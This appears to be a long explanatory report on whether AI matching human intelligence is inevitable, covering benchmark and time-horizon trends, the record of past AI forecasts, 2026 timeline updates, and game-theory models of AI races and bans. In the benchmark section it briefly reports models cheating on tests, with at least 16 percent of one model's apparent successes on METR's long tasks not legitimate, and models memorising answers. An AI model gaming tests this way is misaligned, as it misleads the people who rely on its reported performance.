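Test scores are closer to what people want to know. The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent in September 2026, which is very fast for problems that hard. But a score can't exceed 100 percent, so the curve has to flatten now and can't be extended, however much better the models get.

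The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining many tests into one scale with no top. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, it covers 37 benchmarks. It estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models at the same time, much as examiners do to compare students who sat different papers. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous high. Epoch AI, the research institute that publishes the index, finds that progress sped up on several measures in 2024, around the time companies released the first models trained to reason at length. It adds that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

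The most famous trend comes from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it times skilled professionals on software tasks and then estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's 50 percent time horizon. It measures how hard a task is, not how long the model works, since models usually finish several times faster than people. METR's estimates, some of which come here from Understanding AI and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, include these:

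| Model | Year | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 12 hours (5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours (8.5 to 55) |

METR originally found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recently, according to the post *METR Time Horizons*, it has doubled about every three and a half months, or grown roughly tenfold a year.

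The figures in brackets are METR's ranges of uncertainty, which are wide because METR has nearly run out of hard tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The results therefore depend more and more on METR's statistical methods. When METR (2026) fixed a statistical mistake in March, its estimates of recent models' horizons fell by up to 20 percent. The results also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR moved to a larger set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raised the implied growth in horizons from tenfold a year to seventeenfold.

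The shape of the curve also depends on the units. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon (at 80 percent reliability). The same progress is therefore a straight line on one scale and an exponential curve on the other. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially. But nobody knows how to measure intelligence in units that would make it meaningful to say that it has grown exponentially too.

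### A forecast that failed quickly

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to METR's data. They found that it matched the horizons better than METR's exponential curve did, and that growth had been fastest on June 6, 2025. They suggested that a plateau might be near, but said the data could not rule out either curve.

Astral Codex Ten reports that the next model released overtook the curve fitted by Ge and colleagues. The episode illustrates METR's reason for not fitting S-curves, which is that tiny changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling when growth shows no sign of slowing. Ge and colleagues also measured their curve's errors in hours. The early models had horizons of only a few seconds or minutes, so the fit depended almost entirely on the last few points.

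Ge and colleagues have a better argument than the curve itself. They assume that AI's overall ability is the product of several separate advances, such as bigger models and training in reasoning, and that each follows its own S-curve. They prove that the product then rises steeply until the last advance has passed its midpoint, and flattens after that. This is Kurzweil's cascade of S-curves, except that the number of curves is finite. Kurzweil assumes that another one will always come along, and Ge and colleagues reply that nothing guarantees it. Past data can't settle this, because the trend looks the same whether or not another breakthrough is coming.

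If you understand what drives a trend, you can often estimate when it will end. An epidemic, for example, ends when it runs out of people to infect. The airspeed record stopped rising at about 3,500 kilometres per hour because jet engines reached their limits and no government wanted to pay for something better. For trends that nobody understands well, Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a process will on average last about as long again as it has lasted so far. The rapid growth in AI began around 2019, so under this rule it has an even chance of lasting another seven years and a 22 percent chance of ending within two.

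Lindy's law is a sensible corrective to repeated predictions that a trend is about to end. But it assumes that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life, and people tend to notice trends when the trends are steepest. The law would have given Adams a poor forecast. After sixty years of doubling, it gave coal an even chance of sixty more, and only about one chance in seven that the doubling would stop within the decade, as it did.

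### From scores to abilities

Rising scores don't support the argument if they measure the wrong thing, even if the trend continues forever. Landgrebe and Smith give several reasons for distrusting the scores. The clearest involves SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that companies used for years to advertise their models. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on the set. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found that 59.4 percent had serious flaws, including tests that rejected working solutions. They also found that leading models from several companies could reproduce some of the official answers from memory, presumably because the answers were in the training data.

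Landgrebe and Smith count both findings against the models, but only memorised answers make a model look better than it is. Flawed problems make it look worse, because correct answers to them are marked wrong. OpenAI's audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16 percent of the whole set, and the best scores had levelled off near 80 percent. If someone drew an S-curve through those scores and concluded that AI was reaching its limit, the levelling off would partly reflect the limits of the test.

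Memorisation is still a problem. Some commercial models could guess a multiple-choice option that researchers had hidden from them, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the question before. Leading models scored about 23 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a newer test built partly on private code, while comparable models scored more than 70 percent on the older version. Some of that drop must come from the new tasks being longer and harder. Companies also have strong reasons to aim at the tests that get the most attention, and Landgrebe and Smith cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Models also cheat, and according to Metavert, at least 16 percent of Mythos Preview's apparent successes on METR's long tasks were not legitimate.

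Memorisation can't explain the Navier–Stokes proof, since there was no earlier solution to memorise. But the proof confirms the trend only in mathematics, and is not evidence about work where success is harder to recognise.

The trends look least impressive on that kind of work. METR says that its tasks are much cleaner than real jobs, and that models do considerably worse when people judge the whole result than when software checks it. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that METR's sample of human professionals was small and unrepresentative, and concludes that the chart is nearly worthless. That goes too far, since a biased sample might shift every horizon up or down without creating the growth that people extrapolate. The length of the horizons also depends heavily on how reliably a model must succeed. Every points out that Mythos Preview's horizon falls from 16 hours or more to a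 little over three when METR requires it to succeed 80 percent of the time.

Naam compares the trends with what happens inside AI companies. He calculates that models can do, with 80 percent reliability, research tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on Epoch's index and METR's horizons are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and they can take up to ten times as long as an expert who knows it well. Naam's figure for OpenAI is uncertain because it includes an adjustment for vague instructions and broken tools.

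A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so an exponential trend would close it in about a year and a half at the recent pace if performance on real work doubled as fast as performance on tests. But Naam finds that at OpenAI, performance on real work grew much more slowly than forecast between June and October 2026.

### How far the trends reach

There is now some direct evidence for Kurzweil's feedback loop, in which better computers help people build better computers. On November 5, 2026, METR published a study of Anthropic using the company's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI") reports the study's main finding, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that the extra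 speed did not come from faster growth in computing power, and estimated, with great uncertainty, that about 80 percent of it came from using AI in the research.

If AI can do research, it matters less that chipmakers need 18 times as many people as they once did, as Bloom's team found. But before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the estimate. The measure also favours tasks whose results are easy to verify. Naam mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

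METR saw no sign of a serious obstacle to progress in the next twelve months, though it had changed its mind several times and said it had no confidence in this conclusion. Nobody can extend these trends with much confidence beyond about a year or two. Over that period, it is reasonable to expect AI to keep improving at intellectual work that has a clear goal and a checkable answer. Lindy's law gives an even chance that the pace will last another seven years, and the other arguments provide no firm reason for a much higher or lower estimate.

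Nobody has published a series of scores for continual learning or open-ended projects, so there is no trend to extend to matching an educated adult at every intellectual task. People who extrapolate from software and mathematics to these abilities assume that whatever improves the first group will improve the second. That assumption has done well so far, since training on text has helped with a surprising range of things, and it gives some support to "expected". The support would be stronger if tasks that are hard to check were improving as fast as the rest, but Epoch's and Naam's evidence suggests that they may not be.

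A trend cannot show that computers will inevitably match human intelligence. Every point on METR's chart represents a model that a company paid to train, so the line shows how fast AI improves while people spend heavily on improving it. Predicting whether that spending will continue requires other evidence.

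## The record of past predictions

People were predicting human-level machines long before AI had any trend to extrapolate. Enough of the predicted dates have now passed that we can check how justified their confidence was.

In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter from Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. Butler compared the simple lever with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, then the largest ship in the world, and noted that animals had changed far more slowly than machines. He concluded that machines would one day rule the earth. He called this "simply a question of time" and wrote that no person "of a truly philosophic mind" could question it for a moment, which comes very close to calling the belief self-evident. Butler was at least half joking, since he also imagined two steam engines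 producing offspring. He then urged people to destroy every machine at once, which would be pointless if the outcome were inevitable.

Butler gave no date, so nobody could ever show that he was wrong.

### Forecasts with dates

Once there were computers, the people working on them began to commit themselves. These are the best-known forecasts:

| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
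| 1950 | Alan Turing | A computer will pass for human 30 percent of the time in five-minute conversations | About 2000 | Language models did it in the 2020s |
| 1957 | Herbert Simon and Allen Newell | A computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| 1960 | Herbert Simon | Machines will be able to do any work a man can do | 1980 | Missed |
| 1962 | I. J. Good | A machine will set off an explosion in science by designing better machines | 1978 | Missed |
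| 1967 | Marvin Minsky | People will have "substantially solved" the problem of creating AI | Within a generation | Missed |
| 1970 | I. J. Good | Somebody will build a machine far cleverer than any person | 1984 to 2004 | Missed |

Turing thought his computer would need to store about a billion binary digits, or 125 megabytes, and an ordinary home computer had roughly that much memory in 2000. He predicted the hardware correctly fifty years ahead but overestimated what programmers could do with it. In a BBC discussion in 1952, he said that a machine would need at least a hundred years to stand a chance in a harder test, with no questions barred.

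Simon, who studied how people make decisions, gave the chess forecast in a speech that he wrote with Newell, a computer scientist. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts. Simon also expected that within ten years computers would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired. He distinguished problems that people can state in numbers and solve by a known method from "ill-structured" ones, such as drafting a sick-leave policy. He thought computers would soon master the second kind, because a few programs could already prove theorems in logic, play draughts and tell an O from an A. His dates were far too early, but his distinction was sensible. In 2026 the best evidence of human-level performance still concerns problems with a clear goal and a checkable answer.

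I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, wrote in 1962 that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a baby for many times the money, and a baby Newton for a little more. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), an essay from 1965, he thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build a machine that far surpassed every human intellect before the century ended. His 1959 forecast, that a useful artificial brain was more likely than not within a hundred years, runs until 2059 and has held up far better than the others.

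Some of the early forecasts have a worse reputation than they deserve. Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many of the original sources for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker. Writers often date Simon's remark about "any work that a man can do" to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960. He doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon added that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. That caveat doesn't weaken the forecast much, because Simon could believe both that machines would be able to do every job and that people would keep the jobs where the machines' lead was smallest. Similarly, a lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs the secretary, because her own time is worth more in court.

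In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky, who helped to found AI research at MIT, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Minsky vehemently denied having said this, and the quotation may have been made up. The reporter also called Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a Stanford robot could explore the Moon for months unaided, although it could barely manage a straight corridor. The quotation is therefore poor evidence of what Minsky believed, but his 1967 forecast, which appears in his own book, was wrong.

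### The people who were less sure

Simon, Good and Minsky became famous partly for their predictions, so they may not have been typical. A 1972 poll published by Donald Michie, a leading British AI researcher, asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field how long it would be before a computer showed intelligence at the level of an adult human. By Muehlhauser's reckoning, 27 percent expected this within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent in more than 50.

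Grace (2015) pointed out in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost three quarters of the predictions in Michie's poll had not yet been proved wrong. The second group has since missed its deadline of 2022 too. The remaining 42 percent may include people who thought computers would never match human intelligence, since Michie's published results have no such category. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* adds that he explained very little about how the poll worked. Still, it is the only known expert poll on the question before 2005, and it shows that many specialists were much more cautious than the famous forecasters.

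Some researchers were cautious at the time. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky bet that the IBM 704, a room-sized computer, could read print faster than a person if properly programmed. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new type of computer in which no single component had an easily described function, a description that fits neural networks. In 1972 John McCarthy, who gave AI its name, told Michie that matching human intelligence might take five hundred years or only five, because some fundamental discoveries had not yet been made. That range was too wide to plan around, but it reflected what people knew at the time.

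In 1973 the applied mathematician James Lighthill wrote a pessimistic review of AI for the British research council that funded it. *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his case and the replies of other scientists. One of his main complaints was the "combinatorial explosion". A program can search every possibility in a toy problem, but the number of possibilities multiplies with each further step, so the same program is useless on a real one. The British government then ended its support for AI research at all but two universities.

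Lighthill was largely right about the programs he reviewed, but his objection didn't apply to programs that nobody had written yet. The funding cuts that followed also made his pessimism partly self-fulfilling. He specialised in fluid dynamics, and 53 years later an AI solved that field's most famous open problem.

### Denials that didn't last

In 1961 the American librarian Mortimer Taube argued that computers would not be able to translate languages, because translation takes intuition. Machine translation is now routine.

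Dreyfus is the usual example of a sceptic embarrassed by events. In 1965 he reported that no computer program could play even amateur chess, and two years later an MIT program called Mac Hack beat him. The example is a little unfair, because he was describing the programs of 1965, and Muehlhauser considers his criticisms of that era's methods largely correct. Dreyfus's explanation was easier to refute. He argued that good players see at a glance which part of the board matters, and that a program can't make up for lacking this ability by counting out moves, because the possible moves multiply too fast. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, made up for it by examining about 200 million positions a second, a speed hardly anyone had imagined in 1965.

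In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone, because winning would take general intelligence. He thought that a program good enough to win might get bored and prefer to discuss poetry. Many early AI researchers had also assumed that chess required general intelligence, and concluded that whoever solved it would have reached the core of human thought. Chess turned out not to need general intelligence, so both Hofstadter and the researchers were wrong. When Deep Blue won, people said that Go was different. The astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go, but a computer did so 19 years later.

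### The "twenty years away" study

A standard joke is that AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) checked this in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, had collected 257 predictions made since 1950 from the literature, and 95 of them gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range.

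Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 placed the arrival of AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed followed much the same pattern. One suggested explanation is that such a date is near enough to make a researcher's work seem relevant but too distant to be checked during their career. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for another theory, that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 forecasters gave a date within five years of the end of their own life expectancy.

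Armstrong and Sotala's most striking result, that experts and non-experts make the same predictions, came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each forecaster arrived at a date, with "expert authority" as one of the options. Moravec, Kurzweil and Good were each counted as both an expert and a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

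Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's occupation. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54 percent of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 percent among other AI researchers and 13 percent among people who were neither researchers nor futurists. Half of this last group's predictions were for more than 75 years ahead. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that occupation does matter and that the people most committed to AGI are among the most optimistic.

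The collection was also a poor sample. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removed duplicates and other unsuitable entries and added a few new ones, leaving 65 predictions. By Muehlhauser's count, about 70 percent came from the first AI scientists, one close-knit circle of futurists, and one blogger's interviews. AI Impacts found that people who volunteer a prediction in public give dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answer surveys. A plausible reason, given in AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, is that filling in a survey takes little effort, while writing a book about AI appeals mainly to people with a strong message.

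A forecaster who always says "twenty years" may be reasonable. If she thinks human-level AI has a 3.5 percent chance of arriving in any given year, she will give it about a 50 percent chance of arriving within twenty years, whether she makes the forecast in 1960 or 1990. If she is making a mistake, it is that she never lowers the 3.5 percent as years pass without success.

### What missed dates and failed denials are worth

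The missed dates are mainly evidence against the methods forecasters used to choose them. Armstrong and Sotala explain that these methods were so bad because people learn to judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody forecasting human-level AI ever had. They also distinguish progress that comes from steady work and money, which is fairly predictable, from progress that depends on a new idea, which isn't. Simon's and Good's predictions depended on ideas that nobody had yet had.

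These failures are much weaker evidence about whether human-level AI will ever arrive. For centuries people promised flying machines and perpetual motion machines and kept missing their dates. The aeroplane arrived and the perpetual motion machine never will, so missed dates are to be expected whether or not a technology is possible. Still, a missed date counts slightly against eventual arrival. Suppose someone in 1960 gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 1980, a 40 percent chance of arriving later and a 10 percent chance of never arriving. When 1980 passed without it, she should have raised her estimate for "never" to 10 out of the remaining 50, or 20 percent. Since then, AI that converses and proves theorems should have lowered that figure.

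The failed denials count against a common argument, that machines will not do something because they can't do it now and nobody knows how they could. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala remarked that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, probably wasn't about to be solved, given its age. They were right at the time. The same reasoning would have seemed even stronger in October 2026, when the problem was 167 years old and, by Lindy's law, had an even chance of remaining unsolved until about 2193. But researchers used AI to prove it the next month.

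However, the failure of past denials doesn't show that every remaining one will fail too. A list of abilities that sceptics wrongly called impossible leaves out everything that machines still can't do. A machine's success would also refute "no machine will ever do this" and confirm "some machine will do this one day", but continued failure can't confirm the first or refute the second. Optimists who give no dates would therefore look better over time than sceptics who give none, even if neither group knew anything.

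### The forecasts of 2026

As the years passed, earlier forecasters usually estimated that human-level AI was still as far away as before, or further. In 1962 Good expected it in 16 years, and in 1970 he expected it in 24. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that when researchers from a 2016 survey answered again in 2019, their median date moved from 2062 to 2076, though the change was small enough to be chance. Recent forecasters have moved their predicted dates earlier.

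The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, regularly revises its forecasts of when AI will reach certain milestones. One milestone is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group moved its dates slightly earlier again in August (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

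The change in November was much bigger. In the project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the contributors said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Previously, they had each given it at most a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would put it above the level of an educated adult. Their main new evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. That month, Nextgov/FCW's *"I was seriously wrong"* reported that Sentinel, a forecasting group, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

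These forecasters have much more evidence than Simon had, because they can measure what AI does now. Kokotajlo also has a record, since in 2021 he predicted what the years to 2026 would be like. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls the result "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" as history. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped write the project's best-known scenario, so he isn't a neutral judge, and a single good forecast can be luck. Sentinel's agreement adds less support than it seems to, because both groups follow the same evidence. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field doesn't have a collection of forecasts with known outcomes to check whether events that forecasters call 70 percent likely happen 70 percent of the time.

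If the November forecasts are right, some old ones will look more accurate. Armstrong and Sotala offered their collection of predictions as evidence of how badly people predict AI, and its median date was 2030.

Unlike Butler, the AI Futures Project has made a forecast that anyone can check soon, since 2027 ends in thirteen months. But its dates hold only if nobody deliberately slows AI down by a substantial amount.

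## Whether people could choose not to build it

Forecasters who expect human-level AI generally assume that nobody will stop the research. Anyone who calls human-level AI inevitable has to explain why nobody could stop it. The usual explanation is that companies are competing with each other, as are the United States and China, so if any one of them stopped, the others would carry on.

### The argument from competition

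*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) argues that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it. Vinge used "Singularity" to mean the moment when machines more intelligent than people start to drive progress. He reasoned that any advance in automation gives its owner an advantage in business, war or even art, so a country that outlaws the advance only ensures that somebody else gets it first.

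Cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, reasoned the same way when Chalmers discussed the subject with them. They agreed that the American government wouldn't try to prevent human-level AI, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until scientists agree that it can be safe. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied by pointing to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced more than $53 billion of investment and a plan to build superintelligence.

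In *The Future of Humanity*, Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture, which doesn't depend on competition between rivals. He conjectured that as long as scientific and technological work doesn't effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He reasoned that a neglected technology gets easier to develop as other technologies improve, until a tiny effort is enough. Suppose the cost of building human-level AI halved every year. A project that costs $100 billion today would cost about $95,000 in twenty years, and a government that wanted to prevent it would have to watch every small business in the country.

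Bostrom called this a conjecture. He pointed out that it would be false if people could have developed some important technology but never did, even though other research continued. Someone who thinks a permanent ban on human-level AI could work believes that human-level AI could be such a technology, so citing the conjecture does not refute her.

According to The Guardian's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the *New York Times* in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible", deliberately echoing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. But physicists in several countries knew by 1939 that uranium atoms could split, and only one government had built a bomb by the end of 1945.

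### When winning is dangerous

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, wrote the race down as a game. Two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, a process in which an AI builds a better AI, which builds a better one still. A player who starts it gains 1, and the other player gains nothing from it. Each process that anyone starts also does both players an expected damage of *r*. These are the payoffs for two values of *r*:

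| What the players do | Moderate danger (*r* = 0.75) | Great danger (*r* = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 each | 0 each |
| Only one builds | 0.25 for the builder, −0.75 for the other | −0.5 for the builder, −1.5 for the other |
| Both build | −0.5 each | −2 each |

When the danger is moderate, building is the better choice whatever the other side does. A side that builds gains 0.25 instead of 0 if its rival holds back, and loses 0.5 instead of 0.75 if its rival builds. So both build and end up worse off than if neither had. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and it expresses Vinge's argument in numbers.

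When the danger is great, the same reasoning leads both players not to build, even without a treaty, because building makes each worse off whatever the rival does. In general, building changes a player's own payoff by 1 − *r*. The dilemma exists only when *r* is between 0.5 and 1. Below that range both sides gain from building, and above it neither wants to. In this game, deadly fear of the result stops both players from building, whereas Vinge thought progress would continue even if every government felt such fear.

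This depends on the two dangers adding up, and they might not. Perhaps every such process would end in disaster or none would, and nobody knows which. A second process would then add no danger, so when *r* is 1.5 and both sides build, each loses only 0.5. A player should still hold back if its rival does, but build if its rival builds, since it then faces the risk anyway and may as well have the benefits. Both building and both holding back are therefore stable outcomes. This is a Stag Hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

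Conitzer compares the choice to that of two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, a candle lit by either of them will burn the whole house down, so neither would light candles if they lived there alone. But if one is going to light them regardless, the other gains nothing by sitting in the dark. Conitzer thinks people could end up in this absurd position through habit, because they got used to lighting small, harmless candles before the shops began to sell only enormous ones.

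How much trust the neighbours need depends on how frightened they are. In this version of the game, a player should hold back if it thinks the chance of the other doing the same is above 1/*r*. That threshold is two in three at *r* = 1.5 and one in ten at *r* = 10.

Conitzer's game leaves out the main reason for racing, which is that losing to a rival may be terrible in itself. Roussel and colleagues include it. In their model, a government that races has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, a figure they base on surveys of researchers. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing can be worth as little as 0. Suppose two evenly matched countries are both fairly sure that superintelligence can be built, and the winner takes everything. By the model's formulas, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause and a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as victory would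 be good. If the other races, each will pause only if a catastrophe would be about nine times as bad. A government that believed the 15 percent figure would presumably consider human extinction bad enough to meet both thresholds.

A race is harder to stop when one country is ahead. Suppose one country has an 88 percent chance of winning if both behave the same way. It is willing to pause as long as its rival does, because it keeps its lead. The country that is behind will keep racing unless a catastrophe would be at least 3.6 times as bad as victory would be good, since cutting corners is its best chance of catching up.

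Two of the model's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the prohibition that the model's results favour. The mathematics is sound, but it supports less than the word "moratorium" suggests, because even when both countries pause, one of them later builds superintelligence safely. The model therefore shows that governments could have a selfish reason to delay, but not whether they could decide never to build it.

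Real races also lack a single moment of decision. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game with many rounds. In each round, a player who cuts corners earns 2.4 against a careful rival and 2 against another corner-cutter, while a careful player earns 1 and 0.6 respectively. Over the whole race, two careful players can expect 59 each, and two who always cut corners can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding ruin. Both would therefore do better by being careful if the risk of ruin is above 13 percent, but cutting corners still earns more in every round. Conitzer suggests that people could create a moment of decision by agreeing on a clear line that nobody may cross.

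All these games are about machines far beyond human ability. A government could fear such machines and still want ones that only match an educated adult. It would have reason to avoid human-level AI only if it believed, as Vinge did, that superhuman machines would soon follow.

### How many people would have to agree

Chalmers divided his defeaters into situational ones, such as wars and shortages, and motivational ones, where people don't want to build human-level AI or actively prevent each other from building it. People who call AI inevitable usually make an exception for disasters, so the motivational defeaters are the ones that threaten their claim. Chalmers thought these were the most likely defeaters, but he also thought it far from obvious that there would be any, and he wasn't sure that prevention could work indefinitely.

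A ban that collapsed after two centuries would still have made a great difference to everyone alive today. Borretti, in *On Inevitability*, therefore attaches a number of years to "inevitable", as in "AGI is 5-inevitable". He thinks such claims are false because so few people are in a position to make them true. By his count, there are effectively two companies at the frontier, both in the same city, and they spend hundreds of billions of dollars to push it slightly forward. The researchers who know how to do this, he says, keep moving from one leading company to another.

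Google would presumably dispute the count, and Conitzer names four start-ups that are working on recursive self-improvement. But even a dozen companies would be few enough for governments to find. Garrison Lovely, the journalist who wrote the Guardian essay, adds that they all need enormous numbers of chips, which very few companies supply. Governments could order cloud providers to halt any large training run that broke the rules, and could limit those rules to companies able to spend more than $100 million on a single run.

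This is a good reply to Vinge, who imagined that someone would always evade a ban. It is a weaker reply to Bostrom, because more people should be able to afford to build human-level AI as it gets cheaper. A ban that was easy to enforce in 2027 might be unenforceable by 2060 if computers kept improving, unless governments limited those too. Bans can also lapse for political reasons. A ban with a 2 percent chance of collapsing each year would have only about a 13 percent chance of lasting a century.

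At the other extreme, an outcome can become inevitable because nobody has time to prevent it, like a collision between two ships that are already too close to turn. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, a legislature that takes three years to pass a law is in roughly that position, although the companies' managers could still stop a training run in an afternoon. So people's choices probably matter most over periods of a few years to a few decades, which is also the period most people have in mind when they say that AI is coming.

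Borretti answers the argument about China by saying that Chinese leaders don't want to die either, and that if Americans can understand why superintelligence would be catastrophic, so can they. In Conitzer's terms, he is saying that *r* is well above 1 for both sides. That may be so, but each side in the game acts on what it believes, and many people in both countries think the danger is small or that they can manage it.

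Nir Eisikovits, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Boston, objects to technological determinism in general, which he describes as the belief that nobody can stop an innovation once people have started working on it. His example in Fast Company Middle East's *AI's dominance is not inevitable, according to a tech ethicist* is the smartphone. For years it seemed a fact of life that teenagers would have phones in class, until evidence of harm to their mental health appeared and American school districts began to ban them. This shows that people can change their minds about how to use a technology, but not that they can prevent one, since companies still make smartphones. Eisikovits grants that the determinist argument has "real purchase" in national security, though he thinks it makes governments overlook the chance to agree on limits with their adversaries.

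### Technologies that people held back

The belief that computers will match human intelligence will prove true if a single company anywhere builds one that does, no matter how many others refrain. So the best precedents for restraint would be technologies that nobody built at all, and these are much rarer than technologies that most people gave up.

Human reproductive cloning is one of them. In 1997, scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. The Guardian notes that cloning a person has been technically possible for over a decade, but as far as anyone knows, nobody has done it. Many countries banned it, including Britain in 2001. These bans have been easy to uphold, though, because hardly anybody wants a clone. Most early attempts to clone animals ended in failure or deformity, so trying it on a child would be horrifying. Cloning also gives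 no one an advantage over a rival. A cloned soldier, for example, would take eighteen years to grow up and be no better than the original. Cloning therefore lacked the competitive pressure that Vinge described, which is intense in AI.

A related case went less well. He Jiankui, whom Lovely describes as the only scientist to have genetically engineered human beings, went to prison only after the babies were born. Lovely counts his imprisonment as a success, but imprisoning the developers of a human-level AI after they had built it would be too late to prevent it.

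Nuclear power is a better test of whether people will give up something valuable. Italians voted against it in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and their last reactors had closed by 1990. Germany shut its last ones in 2023. In both countries, voters' fear of an accident outweighed the value of a large supply of electricity that produces very little carbon. Borretti exaggerates when he says that nuclear power is "effectively illegal everywhere", since France gets most of its electricity from it. But he is right that rich countries often regulate a profitable technology until it stops growing, so the profits AI could bring don't show that people would be unable to resist it.

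Giving up nuclear power was fairly easy, however, because people could burn gas or buy electricity from neighbouring countries. Italy, for example, has imported a lot from France. Countries also have no reason to fear a neighbour for having more power stations. A country that banned the development of human-level AI could likewise buy AI services from abroad, which would make the ban easier to live with, but the AI would still be developed elsewhere.

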